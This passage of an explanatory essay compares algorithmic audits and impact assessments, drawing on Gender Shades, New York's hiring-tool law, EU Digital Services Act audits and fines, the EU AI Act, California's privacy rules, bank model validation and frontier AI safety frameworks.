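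For that audit, *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The services got the gender of lighter-skinned men wrong at most 0.8% of the time, but their error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%.

No law set a maximum error rate. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later in 2018 with the companies' updated services and added two companies that the first audit had not covered:

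| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The contrast suggests that public criticism pushed the first three companies to improve, but it isn't proof. The first audit didn't include Amazon and Kairos, so they may have been improving too. The second audit also used the same photographs, and a product can improve more on a known test than on new faces. Still, an error rate that falls from 34.5% to 4.1% within about a year of an audit is better evidence of an effect than exists for most audits.

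*Gender Shades* didn't need a legal standard because the companies sold a service that was meant to identify gender correctly, so a wrong answer was a defect by their own account. The error rates of 0.8% and 34.7% were also so far apart that nobody needed to debate the exact threshold.

The audit did not settle whether anyone should sell such a service. Os Keyes argued in 2018 that software that infers gender from faces harms transgender people because of how it is designed. Lowering the error rate for darker-skinned women would not answer that objection. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would stop offering gender classification, but an accuracy test alone could not have shown that it should.

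An auditor can test a company's other claims in the same way. The seller that described its screening features as "not influenced by any biases" made a specific claim. Auditors could use paired CVs to show that it is false, without deciding which fairness measure the law should adopt.

Testing companies' claims rewards those that promise little. The lawyer's phrase "We monitor results across demographic groups" would pass almost any test, since reviewing a spreadsheet once a year counts as monitoring. The accord has the same weakness, because a company with modest intentions can easily fulfil them. Testing claims works best on products whose sellers must make strong claims to attract customers.

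Financial audits also came before detailed standards. The British Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required companies to appoint auditors and give shareholders a "full and fair" balance sheet, without prescribing how to draw one up. Parliament made audits optional in 1856 and compulsory again in 1900. Auditors worked without common accounting standards for over a century, until British accountants started issuing them in the early 1970s.

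Financial auditors could do useful work without accounting standards because shareholders already agreed that some things, such as a director stealing cash, were harmful. But auditors had much less to go on when the accounts depended on judgement. In 1967, the British manufacturer AEI forecast a profit of £10 million while it was resisting a takeover by its rival GEC. After the takeover, its accounts for the same year showed a loss of £4.5 million. The accountants attributed about £5 million of the difference to facts and £9.5 million to judgement, such as how to value unfinished work.

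The affair embarrassed the profession and helped persuade it to write common standards. This supports the case for auditing first, because the failures showed what the standards had to cover. It also supports the case for agreeing on standards first, because shareholders had spent decades relying on audited profits that another accountant could have reported as losses.

### Which audits the argument defeats

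The argument is strongest against an audit that certifies a system as fair or safe when nobody outside the company and its auditor has defined what those words require. A "pass" under Local Law 144 is one example, and a statement that a model is safe because its maker's controls operate as intended would be another. The crime laboratory made the same kind of claim when it concluded that its DNA software had performed as expected without ever defining an acceptable error rate.

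The work behind these certificates can still be sound. An auditor can accurately report an impact ratio of 0.70 or confirm that a monitor catches half of all break-in attempts. A regulator or customer can use that information if the auditor also states who chose the measure, whether they chose it before seeing the results, and what the company was aiming for.

An audit that tests a factual hypothesis requires almost no agreement on what counts as harm. A journalist who submits paired CVs can find out whether a career break lowers a candidate's rank without deciding how large a drop would be unacceptable. Some idea of harm still guides the work, because the journalist needs a reason to test career breaks rather than, for example, the CV's font. But readers who disagree with that idea can still accept the result. If the drop is forty places, they can argue about whether the law should allow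 a drop of that size.

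## Why might documentation and checklists need each other?

A journalist who submits paired CVs has to choose which of the hundreds of details in a CV to vary. If they have read that the developers gave missing reviews the lowest score, they will try career breaks early. Otherwise, they may spend a month testing names, universities and postcodes and find nothing.

Auditors can use developers' explanations to decide what to test, and readers of those explanations can rely on auditors to check whether they are true. This is the argument for combining bottom-up documentation with a top-down checklist, although each can be useful without the other. *Gender Shades* succeeded without any documents from the companies, and an assessment that nobody audited could still help an investigator years later. The argument is stronger for tools like the ranking tool, whose faults are harder to guess from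 outside.

### What auditors learn from developers

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the ability of outsiders to check an AI system against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. This depends partly on what the developers wrote down at the time. An auditor who starts two years after launch can measure how a ranking tool treats applicants today, but can't examine records that the developers threw away before training it. Critics who lack full access often have to invent their own methods, according to Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up*.

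Missing records can also weaken a lawsuit. Black video makers sued YouTube, claiming that its filters restricted their videos because of race. As evidence, they said that Google, YouTube's owner, had fired Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, for complaining about biased filtering tools. The court said it could not tell whether YouTube used the same tools. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, blame the lack of documentation, though the plaintiffs also had no evidence of intentional discrimination.

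Developers' accounts also help an auditor choose the right calculation. Under Lam and colleagues' criteria for New York's hiring law, a company must justify which outcome it counts as favourable. The auditor then judges whether, for example, interview rates or hiring rates would suit the tool better, and must know how recruiters use the rankings to do so. Where recruiters rarely look past the first page, one auditor reads about this in the company's risk assessment and tells the colleague checking the impact ratios.

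A document may also point to a problem that no checklist includes. *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making* (Waldman, 2019) retells an experiment in which researchers gave a program photographs of dogs and wolves. The program classified many new photographs correctly, but it had learned to look for snow, which was more common in the pictures of wolves. An auditor who required 90% accuracy might have passed it. If the researchers had documented that most of the wolves in their photographs stood in snow, the auditor would have had a reason to test the program on photographs of wolves on grass.

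### Why the explanations need checking

Developers do most of the documenting, so they choose what to include. Metcalf and colleagues add that the law can give a company a reason not to look for problems. An audit weakens this incentive. If an outsider is going to measure older applicants' results anyway, the developers gain little by not checking and have some reason to check first.

But auditing what developers write could also make them write more vaguely, if the law punishes only false answers. Suppose one company states that "applicants over 40 do as well as younger ones" and another that "we take age fairness seriously". An auditor can test only the first statement, so only the first company risks being punished.

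The auditor therefore has to treat an answer too vague to test as a failure to answer. Lam and colleagues' procedure works somewhat like this, because a tool fails if the evidence doesn't satisfy every criterion.

Auditors can't verify every part of an explanation. They can ask the data broker what its licence cost, but they can't prove that the price was the developers' real reason for rejecting the data.

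### The cycle in the hiring example

As Goodman and Trehu describe it in their German Marshall Fund paper, people often imagine that transparency opens the black box and audits follow. The argument for combination goes further, because the result of an audit should change what developers have to document next. With the ranking tool, one round might go like this:

1. The developers write that they trained the tool on people the employer had already hired, because only those people have performance reviews. They add that the tool never sees anyone's age, so they expect no disadvantage for older applicants.
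2. An auditor tests that claim, although New York's list doesn't cover age. Of the 700 applicants, 200 are 40 or older, and 40 of them get an interview. So do 140 of the 500 younger applicants. The selection rates are 20% and 28%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.71 and a z of about 2.2. The claim fails.
3. The auditor goes back to the documents to look for a cause. Most of the past hires had recently left university, so the tool has learned from very few long careers. The auditor moves the graduation date on some CVs back by twenty years, and they drop in the rankings.
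4. The regulator adds a comparison by age to the list for all hiring tools.
5. In their next assessment, the developers have to explain the gap and what they did about it. They write that they have removed graduation dates and expect the gap to close, which gives the auditor a new claim to test.

The makers of other hiring tools now have to check for the problem even if they never mentioned age. Like other targets, the new test can be met without fixing the problem, since a tool that doesn't use graduation dates may still infer age from the number of past jobs. An auditor who read the developers' explanation would know to check for that.

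### What stops the cycle

The developers' remark about age is useless if nobody reads it, and an auditor who worked only from New York's list would not have used it. Metcalf and colleagues want regulators to give researchers a portal to the assessments and to summaries of trends, so that reading them doesn't depend on one official.

Readers also need someone with the power to demand changes. German journalists tested software that scored people's personalities from video interviews, and found that adding a bookcase to the background significantly changed the scores. Metcalf and colleagues use the case to argue that even a striking audit doesn't create a legal duty to fix anything. They note that companies acted voluntarily after the best-known audits, out of goodwill or to protect public trust in them.

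Finally, somebody has to revise the checklist. An auditor who discovered the age gap in New York could publicise it, but other employers' audits would still omit age. Canada, by contrast, has revised its questionnaire several times, and it now includes a question about proxies. Metcalf and colleagues propose regular feedback between regulators and standards bodies such as NIST, where researchers and campaigners can argue for better measures.

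### Audits inside assessments, and assessments inside audits

Sloane and Moss regard audits and assessments as complementary and want regulators to consider how the findings of each add to the other's. Other proposals make one part of the other. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance* (2023) defines the terms so that an audit can form part of an impact assessment. The maker of the ranking tool might hold workshops on how the tool could affect people, then commission an audit of the measurable issues raised there.

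Lam and colleagues do the reverse by putting a risk assessment inside the audit, along with a check of the company's governance. The governance check requires someone at the company to be accountable for bias, to have enough influence to change the product, and to have carried out these duties before the audit begins. The risk assessment must identify the relevant risks of bias and evaluate them appropriately.

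New York's law requires neither addition, so a rival auditor could skip both, charge less and still produce a valid bias audit. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that almost nothing stops auditors from winning clients by making their audits easy to pass. They have used their framework for audits in New York since 2022, but their first-page example is hypothetical, so it can't show how often a risk assessment changes what an auditor tests.

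### A regulator that answers to the public

Metcalf and colleagues focus more on who has to answer to whom than on which document contains which. They build on the work of Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, who described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the ranking tool, the developers are the actor and a regulator is the forum.

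Metcalf and colleagues add the public as a third party because a regulator that deals only with companies tends to drift towards their priorities. The people affected by the tool therefore need a way to challenge the regulator, usually in court.

Environmental law is their model. People who object to a project under the National Environmental Policy Act sue the agency that accepted the assessment, not the company that wants to build. They can argue that the assessment ignored an important effect or measured one badly, or that the agency should have recommended a less harmful design.

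Campaigners used such cases to press agencies to consider whether projects added to pollution in poor and minority neighbourhoods. In 1994, President Clinton ordered federal agencies to address the issue, and it became part of environmental assessments. This was much like the cycle in the hiring example, except that the people living with the harm helped identify what the assessments had missed.

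The gain wasn't permanent. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that May the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what an environmental review must cover.

Older job applicants would also find it harder to sue than people who live beside a planned highway. A US federal court will hear a case only from someone with standing, which requires a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent. Rejected applicants may not know that software ranked them, let alone that the software's impact assessment left out age.

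Metcalf and colleagues hope that a law on algorithmic assessments would create procedural rights that courts would enforce. But they describe rulings in which "bare procedural violations" were not enough for standing, so applicants would probably still have to show that a poor assessment affected them. The regulator would also have to approve assessments, not just collect them, or there might be no decision to challenge.

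Some applicants can take their complaints to court without such a law. In May 2025, a federal judge preliminarily allowed applicants aged 40 and over to bring a collective claim that Workday's screening software disadvantaged them because of their age. Workday denies the claim.

The documents could be useful even to people who never sue. Metcalf and colleagues would give the public access to at least a system's purpose and limits, the features it learned from, and the criteria its makers used to measure fairness. People should also get enough information to compare the makers' claims with how the system performs in practice.

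### Waldman's case for testing the model

Selbst cites Waldman for the view that only audits, not impact assessments, can constrain companies. Waldman's 2019 essay goes further and rejects impact assessments, checklists and procedural audits as proof that an algorithm respects social values, because a company can use any of them as a paper trail against the people its algorithm harms.

Legislators may also think their job is done once they have required the paperwork. Waldman compares this with the right to a lawyer, which the Supreme Court extended to poor defendants in 1963. The legal scholar Paul Butler argues that this right made the criminal justice system look fairer and discouraged people from asking how it is stacked against the poor.

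Waldman would instead have independent experts test the model itself, before and after launch, and would bar the use of any tool that fails. *Gender Shades* is one of the essay's examples. On this view, if the tool fails a test for age discrimination, nobody should use it, however well the developers explain why they chose review scores.

This is persuasive when the experts know what to test. For face analysis, error rates by skin colour and gender were a natural choice of test, but an expert might never think to check for missing performance reviews. Waldman's values include equality, dignity and privacy, and somebody has to turn these into tests. Waldman also accepts that courts need to know what steps a company took to avoid harm, which testing the model can't reveal.

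Legislators could still act on the warning by giving companies no legal credit for merely completing an assessment, but this would conflict with a safe harbour for companies that admit problems. As a compromise, they could penalise false and missing answers instead of rewarding finished forms. Auditors would then be needed to catch the false answers.

### AI Now's case for firmer rules

The AI Now Institute proposed impact assessments for public agencies in 2018, but by 2023 it was much more sceptical. It argued that audits, impact assessments and rules on access to data are all procedures, which large companies can absorb as a cost of doing business. By then, Microsoft had published its own impact assessment template, and Google, Meta and others had publicised their internal auditing work. A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce had told Congress that prescriptive regulation was premature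 and that business supported voluntary frameworks.

AI Now objects that these procedures leave much of the work to researchers and harmed communities, who have the least money to do it. It also fears that the procedures displace bright-line rules, such as a ban on a particular use of AI. Combining the procedures could make this displacement worse, because a company could publish both a thoughtful assessment and a clean audit of software that nobody should sell, and the two together would look more rigorous than either one alone.

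The industry's preferences give the suspicion some support. *Impact Assessments*, a paper by the consultancy Access Partnership and the hiring software company Workday, promotes impact assessments and criticises third-party auditing for lacking technical and professional standards. The criticism is fair, and Lam and colleagues make a similar one, but it also favours the method in which a company examines itself.

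It is harder to show that audits and assessments prevent firmer rules. The European Union's AI Act bans some systems and requires assessments of others, a combination that *Obligations to assess* (Oduro, Moss and Metcalf, 2022) described when the act was still a proposal. When Colorado dropped its compulsory assessments, it turned to notices and explanations rather than a ban. Two examples don't settle the question, but legislators who reject these procedures don't necessarily want stricter rules.

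AI Now also sees value in some kinds of audit and assessment. It contrasts broad audits with narrow inspections, in which a regulator checks a company against a clear standard of harm and may take testimony from its executives. It sees promise in "governance audits", which require companies to document how they design, manage and oversee their algorithms. It also notes that regulators can use the paper trail from data protection impact assessments to monitor compliance. A regulator who uses that trail to decide what to inspect is already combining documentation with testing.

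### Small developers and empty documents

Doing both also costs more than doing one. Oduro and colleagues warn that developers will have to measure effects on people and communities, as well as the error rates they are used to measuring, and will need staff who know how to consult the public. The added cost is one way the rules could entrench large companies, which can spread it over more customers. If one round of assessment and audit costs $60,000, a seller with 300 customers can recover it by charging each $200, while a seller with three would have to charge each $20,000.

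Two people can sell a tool that ranks a million applicants, so although exempting small companies would be simple, it would be better to base the duties on how many people a tool affects and how badly it could hurt them. A regulator could also publish standard tests so that small developers don't have to pay someone to design their own, though they would still pay more per customer than larger rivals.

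An auditor might also check only that a document exists. One of Lam and colleagues' criteria is that the company "shall have completed a risk assessment", and an auditor in a hurry could find the file and stop there. Their other criteria concern what the assessment contains, and the auditor can interview the people who wrote it. But the auditor has to judge whether those people evaluated a risk "appropriately", and a lenient auditor may attract more clients.

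Random checks, like those on the factories in Gujarat, would help. After a company submits its assessment, the regulator could pick a few factual claims at random and have someone else test them. The company wouldn't know in advance which claims would be tested. If three of twenty claims were false, testing five would give about a 60% chance of including at least one false one. If an assessment contained no testable claims, the regulator could reject it for that reason alone.

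## Where have the two been combined, and with what results?

None of the main laws on algorithms relies on random checks of this kind. But several require a company to describe its system's risks in writing and put someone else in charge of checking the company. Of these, the European Union's Digital Services Act has the fullest public record.

### The Digital Services Act

The act puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, or 10% of its population. The maker of the ranking tool is far too small to qualify, but the list of these services includes LinkedIn, where many employers look for candidates. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, added ChatGPT to the list in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

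Under Article 34, each company must identify, analyse and assess the "systemic risks" of its service, including those from its algorithms. It must do this every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The law lists broad areas, such as illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and the protection of minors, and the company explains in its own words how its service might cause harm in them. Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks it finds. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, draws on the published assessments for a yearly report.

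Article 37 requires the company to hire an outside auditor every year. In Moss and colleagues' scheme, this auditor is a second party. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the act, and Dahlgren and Wagner (2025) say that analysing the risk assessment is a key part of the work. New York's bias auditors, by contrast, don't have to read what the developers wrote. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The company must adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain in writing why it won't, and it must publish the documents. The Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for violating the act.

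### What the auditors concluded

KPMG, itself one of the auditors, counts the audit opinions from the first two rounds in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The rounds covered 19 services in 2024 and 23 in 2025.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
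| Opinions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

Most services passed on most duties but failed overall, because one negative opinion is normally enough to make the overall opinion negative. The shares for single duties also leave out every duty on which the auditor reached no conclusion. That matters most for the duties about risk, where the second round went like this:

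| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how features such as recommendation algorithms affect them | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce the risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

There are so few services that 5% is just one of them. On the much simpler duty to keep the assessment's supporting documents, 87% of services got a positive opinion.

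The auditors struggled because nobody had told them what a good risk assessment looks like. KPMG attributes the many comments to the "broad and subjective interpretation" of Articles 34 and 35 and says more guidance is needed. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports from the first round and found that auditors had mostly checked procedures, asking whether the company had a documented process and had matched each risk with a safeguard.

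At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. None of them said that a particular feature should have had one. That would have required a threshold for "critical impact", which the Digital Services Act doesn't provide. Some companies filled such gaps themselves. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists benchmarks that platforms defined for their own audits among the audit reports' more useful disclosures. Readers can at least see which standard the company chose.

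Before the first round, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) warned in *Auditing Recommender Systems* that audits without concrete guidelines would invite "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to make their practices look legitimate. They proposed turning each broad risk into a scenario that an auditor can test. For example, harm to mental well-being becomes the hypothesis that a platform's recommendations show too much material about self-harm to a young adult in a personal crisis. The auditor then chooses a measurement, such as the spread of that material or a survey of users, and reports it in enough detail for others to repeat the test. This would let auditors compare platforms, although someone would still have to decide what amount of such material is excessive.

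Auditors also disagreed about narrower duties, such as the requirement that platforms let users declare that a post is commercial, which matters for influencers. According to DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, every platform passed, although the auditors seemed to understand the duty differently and some tested it more rigorously than others.

The rise in positive opinions is therefore hard to interpret. KPMG calls it a steady improvement and says companies' procedures have matured. Campaign groups that read the assessments themselves were less impressed. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) describes five major gaps in the assessments from 2023 to 2025 and says that the assessments, in their current form, are unlikely to provide meaningful transparency. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive change in how companies deal with risks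 to elections and public debate between two sets of assessments.

The campaigners want stricter rules and KPMG sells audits, so neither is neutral, but both could be right. A company can get a better audit opinion by writing down its procedure and training its staff, without making the assessment any more specific.

### X changes its auditor

In the first round of audits, the consultancy FTI gave X, formerly Twitter, the only negative opinions on risk that any service received. Albert recounts that FTI faulted X for not properly analysing how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affect the risks. X's policy "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. FTI also objected that X had described this policy only as a safeguard, although leaving the posts up could also create a risk.

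X refused to carry out the recommendations, partly because the Commission was already investigating it and might reach different conclusions. X then hired another auditor, BDO. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, to withhold their conclusion on any duty the Commission is investigating. The group reasons that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also worry about liability if the Commission later contradicts them. BDO followed the advice, so the second audit reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

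Companies change auditors for ordinary reasons too, and some audit systems require it. But only two of the 19 services changed auditors between rounds. The factories in Gujarat could also replace an auditor they disliked, until the state started assigning auditors at random.

The industry group's advice is probably the more serious problem, because it leaves the public without an auditor's conclusion in the cases where the regulator has most reason for concern. In the first round, auditors gave AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok no opinion on their risk duties for this reason.

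### Fines that used the assessments

In December 2025, the European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), €120 million against X, for a misleading "verified" badge, a poor public archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. Fabbri (2026) explains in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that the Commission did not publish its reasoning, but the US House Judiciary Committee released the decision in January 2026.

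The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) uses X's risk assessment against the company. X had admitted in the assessment that it knew of certain risks connected with the badge, and the Commission found that it had not seriously addressed them. X objected that using assessments this way gives companies a bad incentive, a worry Selbst raises about records that become evidence in court. The Commission replied that companies would treat the assessment as "a mere formality" if it had to ignore what they write.

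X also pointed out that its auditor had given it a positive conclusion on the advertising archive. The Commission answered that it need not accept an audit at face value, then cited the audit's own findings against that conclusion. The law requires an interface through which other programs can search the archive. The auditors had tried this interface and got an error message, although they had every type of account they were supposed to need. They had also written that the archive's search results were "overly challenging for the average user". An auditor's record of its tests can therefore be more useful than its opinion.

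The most important evidence came from the Commission's own tests of the archive. The Commission also cited research in which only 58% of a sample of advertisements shown to French users appeared in the archive.

The European Commission fined Temu, an online marketplace, over an inadequate risk assessment. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the company based its 2024 assessment on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, and so seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. The assessment also did not properly consider how recommendations and paid influencers could spread such products. An independent organisation bought products from Temu on the Commission's behalf, and a very high percentage of the phone chargers it selected failed basic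 safety tests.

This is close to the combination described in the last section, with a written claim, an outside test and a penalty when the two don't match. But a regulator arranged the test, not the auditor Temu had to hire. The Commission's announcement doesn't mention an audit among its main evidence, and according to KPMG, Temu had not published one by December 2025. Temu considers the fine disproportionate. It told Jahangir (2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine*) that the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems.

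In July 2026 the Commission fined another marketplace, AliExpress, €550 million for failing to assess and reduce similar risks (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). AliExpress had not realistically assessed whether it had enough staff to review potentially illegal products, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026). The fine was the largest under the act so far, and AliExpress too called it disproportionate (Jahangir, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, 2026). AliExpress was one of the four services whose first auditor had given no opinion on these duties.

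A company now has reasons both to admit risks and to hide them, since X's admissions were used as evidence but Temu's generalities cost it more. Companies may respond by describing a risk but attributing it to sources outside their own service. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that X's latest assessment acknowledges that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce. The assessment mostly discusses images that people make elsewhere, although X is under investigation over images made with its own chatbot, Grok.

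### A benchmark for protecting children

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, which it uses as a benchmark when enforcing the separate duty in Article 28. Scott and Jahangir report that most companies now compare their practices with the guidelines, which they had not done in the previous year's documents. Snapchat, for example, added the risks that children under 13 access its service and that criminals recruit children there. Some of the documents for 2026 were still missing on 1 December, so nobody can yet compare the share of positive opinions with earlier rounds.

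The guidelines also make it easier to see when a company and its auditor disagree. Pornhub again declined to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI, its auditor, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

Companies have less guidance on other risks. The European Board for Digital Services is supposed to identify best practices in its yearly report, but the second report describes what companies do without recommending any of it, and warns readers not to treat the report as guidance on compliance. Researchers, including a group described in CERRE's *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA*, are trying to define good practice instead.

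### The EU AI Act's two assessments

The AI Act divides the work between the company that makes a system and the organisation that uses it. The act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk, which includes the ranking tool. Its maker would have to write technical documentation covering the key design choices, the reasons for them, the assumptions about the people the tool will rank and what the tool is designed to optimise. To do this honestly, the maker would have to disclose the use of review scores and explain why it uses them. This is one of the more open-ended duties in current law, but it doesn't require the maker to list the alternatives it rejected.

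The maker then carries out a conformity assessment, which checks the tool, its documentation and the company's quality management against the act's requirements. For hiring tools, the maker does this itself, so it is an internal audit. Outside assessors examine some biometric systems and some products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. A national authority can later demand the documentation, order corrections or take a tool off the market. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

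The act's requirements are broad. For instance, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its maker must examine the training data for possible biases. Technical standards are supposed to make these requirements precise, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it complies with the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. That October they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work and aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

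Some users of high-risk systems must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using them. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, how it could harm them, who will supervise it and what they will do if something goes wrong. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A city council that bought the ranking tool would have to write an assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not.

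The user sends the results to a national authority on a standard questionnaire, and public bodies also put a summary in an EU database. Nobody has to approve the assessment or test its claims. The act doesn't list this duty among those that carry the fines above, so the penalty for skipping the assessment depends on national law.

The order of the two assessments also makes it hard to use one to check the other. The maker finishes the conformity assessment before it sells the tool, and the council writes its assessment afterwards, using information from the maker. If the council predicted that the tool would harm people with career breaks, it would do so after the maker had already declared that the tool complied.

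Neither assessment has produced results yet. The duties for listed uses such as hiring were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. One of the main reasons for the postponement was that the standards were late. The EU has therefore chosen to wait for the criteria before requiring the checks, whereas under the Digital Services Act the audits came before the criteria.

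### California's privacy rules

California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, require both a risk assessment and an audit but don't connect them. A large employer in the state would have to write a risk assessment before it let the ranking tool make hiring decisions. The employer must explain the tool's logic, including its assumptions and limits, and describe how it will use the rankings, what harm they could do and how it will prevent that harm. It can't describe its purpose in generic terms such as "to improve our services".

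The rules apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, so an employer whose recruiters actually make the decisions could avoid this part, much as employers can in New York.

From April 2028, companies must send the state's privacy agency a summary of how many assessments they have done and what kinds of information those covered, with an executive's sworn statement that the company did the assessments. Companies have to hand over the full text only if the agency or the attorney general demands it, and they then have 30 days to do so.

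The audit covers cybersecurity. Companies that handle a lot of personal data, or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing it, must commission one every year. The first audits are due between April 2028 and April 2030, with the largest companies first. The auditor can be an employee who is independent of the security team, and must rely mainly on evidence such as documents, tests and interviews, not on managers' assurances. The report has to list weaknesses and the company's plan for fixing them.

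But the auditor doesn't have to examine the risk assessment. The audit covers matters such as encryption, passwords and staff access to data. If the employer had named encryption as a safeguard, the auditor might happen to check that claim. But the auditor could confirm that the applicants' CVs are secure without finding out that the tool ranks people with career breaks at the bottom.

### Bank models

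American banks have paired documentation with testing for much longer. In 2000, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on checking models. In 2011, it and the Federal Reserve published a fuller version, which covered the models banks use to set prices, estimate losses and decide who gets a loan.

Under the 2011 guidance, developers documented a model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works, its limits and its key assumptions. They also had to record evidence for their choices of theory, data and calculations. Other people, usually in a separate department of the bank, then validated the model in three ways:

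1. They judged whether the design was sound, partly by reading the developers' evidence and comparing the model with alternatives.
2. They monitored it in use, to confirm that it still worked as markets and customers changed.
3. They compared its predictions with what happened.

The third check gives banks a criterion that developers of hiring software rarely have. Suppose a model estimates a daily loss that a bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. Over 250 trading days, the bank should expect larger losses on 2.5 days. If it has them on ten, the model is probably wrong, because a correct model would produce ten or more only about once in 4,000 such periods. The comparison is harder for loans, since a bank doesn't learn whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

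The guidance called this work "effective challenge". The validators needed the expertise to find faults, incentives to look for them and enough influence to get the model changed. They could recommend that the bank restrict or rebuild a model. Internal auditors then checked whether the bank followed its own procedure, and government examiners could criticise a bank that didn't.

It is not clear how well this works, even though the practice is not new. In January 2012, reviewers at JPMorgan Chase approved a new model for measuring risk at one of its trading offices. The office then lost more than $6 billion. The new model had shown about half as much risk as the old one. The bank's own investigation found that a spreadsheet had divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new values instead of their average. If a rate rose from 2% to 3%, the correct answer was 1 / 2.5, or 40%, but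 the spreadsheet gave 1 / 5, or 20%. The reviewers had concentrated on the method and on test results that the trading office supplied. Their review resembles the kind of audit Lam and colleagues prefer, in which the auditor verifies the company's own calculations.

The economists Matthew Plosser and João Santos found a more general problem in a 2018 study. Among American banks that shared the same loans, those with less capital tended to give lower risk estimates. They had the most to gain from low estimates, because regulators let banks hold less capital against safer loans, and validation evidently hadn't removed that incentive. Neither example shows how much worse the models would have been without validators.

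On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a looser version. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It still calls for documentation, validation and independent challenge, according to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). But the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the regulators, says it sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", as quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). Regulators can still object when poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks another law, according to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026).

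The regulators also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) reports that the new model risk management guidance covers conventional AI models but excludes generative AI and AI agents. The regulators plan to ask for comments on those systems separately. For now, the longest-running combination of documentation and testing doesn't cover them.

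### Safety frameworks for the most capable AI

Developers of the most capable AI models increasingly have to write a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers they test for, what results would worry them and what they would do about it. Three sets of rules turn these documents into something that an authority can enforce:

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
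|---|---|---|---|
| What the company writes | A safety framework and a report on each model | A published framework and a report on each new model | A published framework |
| Who checks | The Commission's AI Office, with outside evaluators in many cases | The state attorney general | A new state office and the attorney general |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
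| When it applies | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

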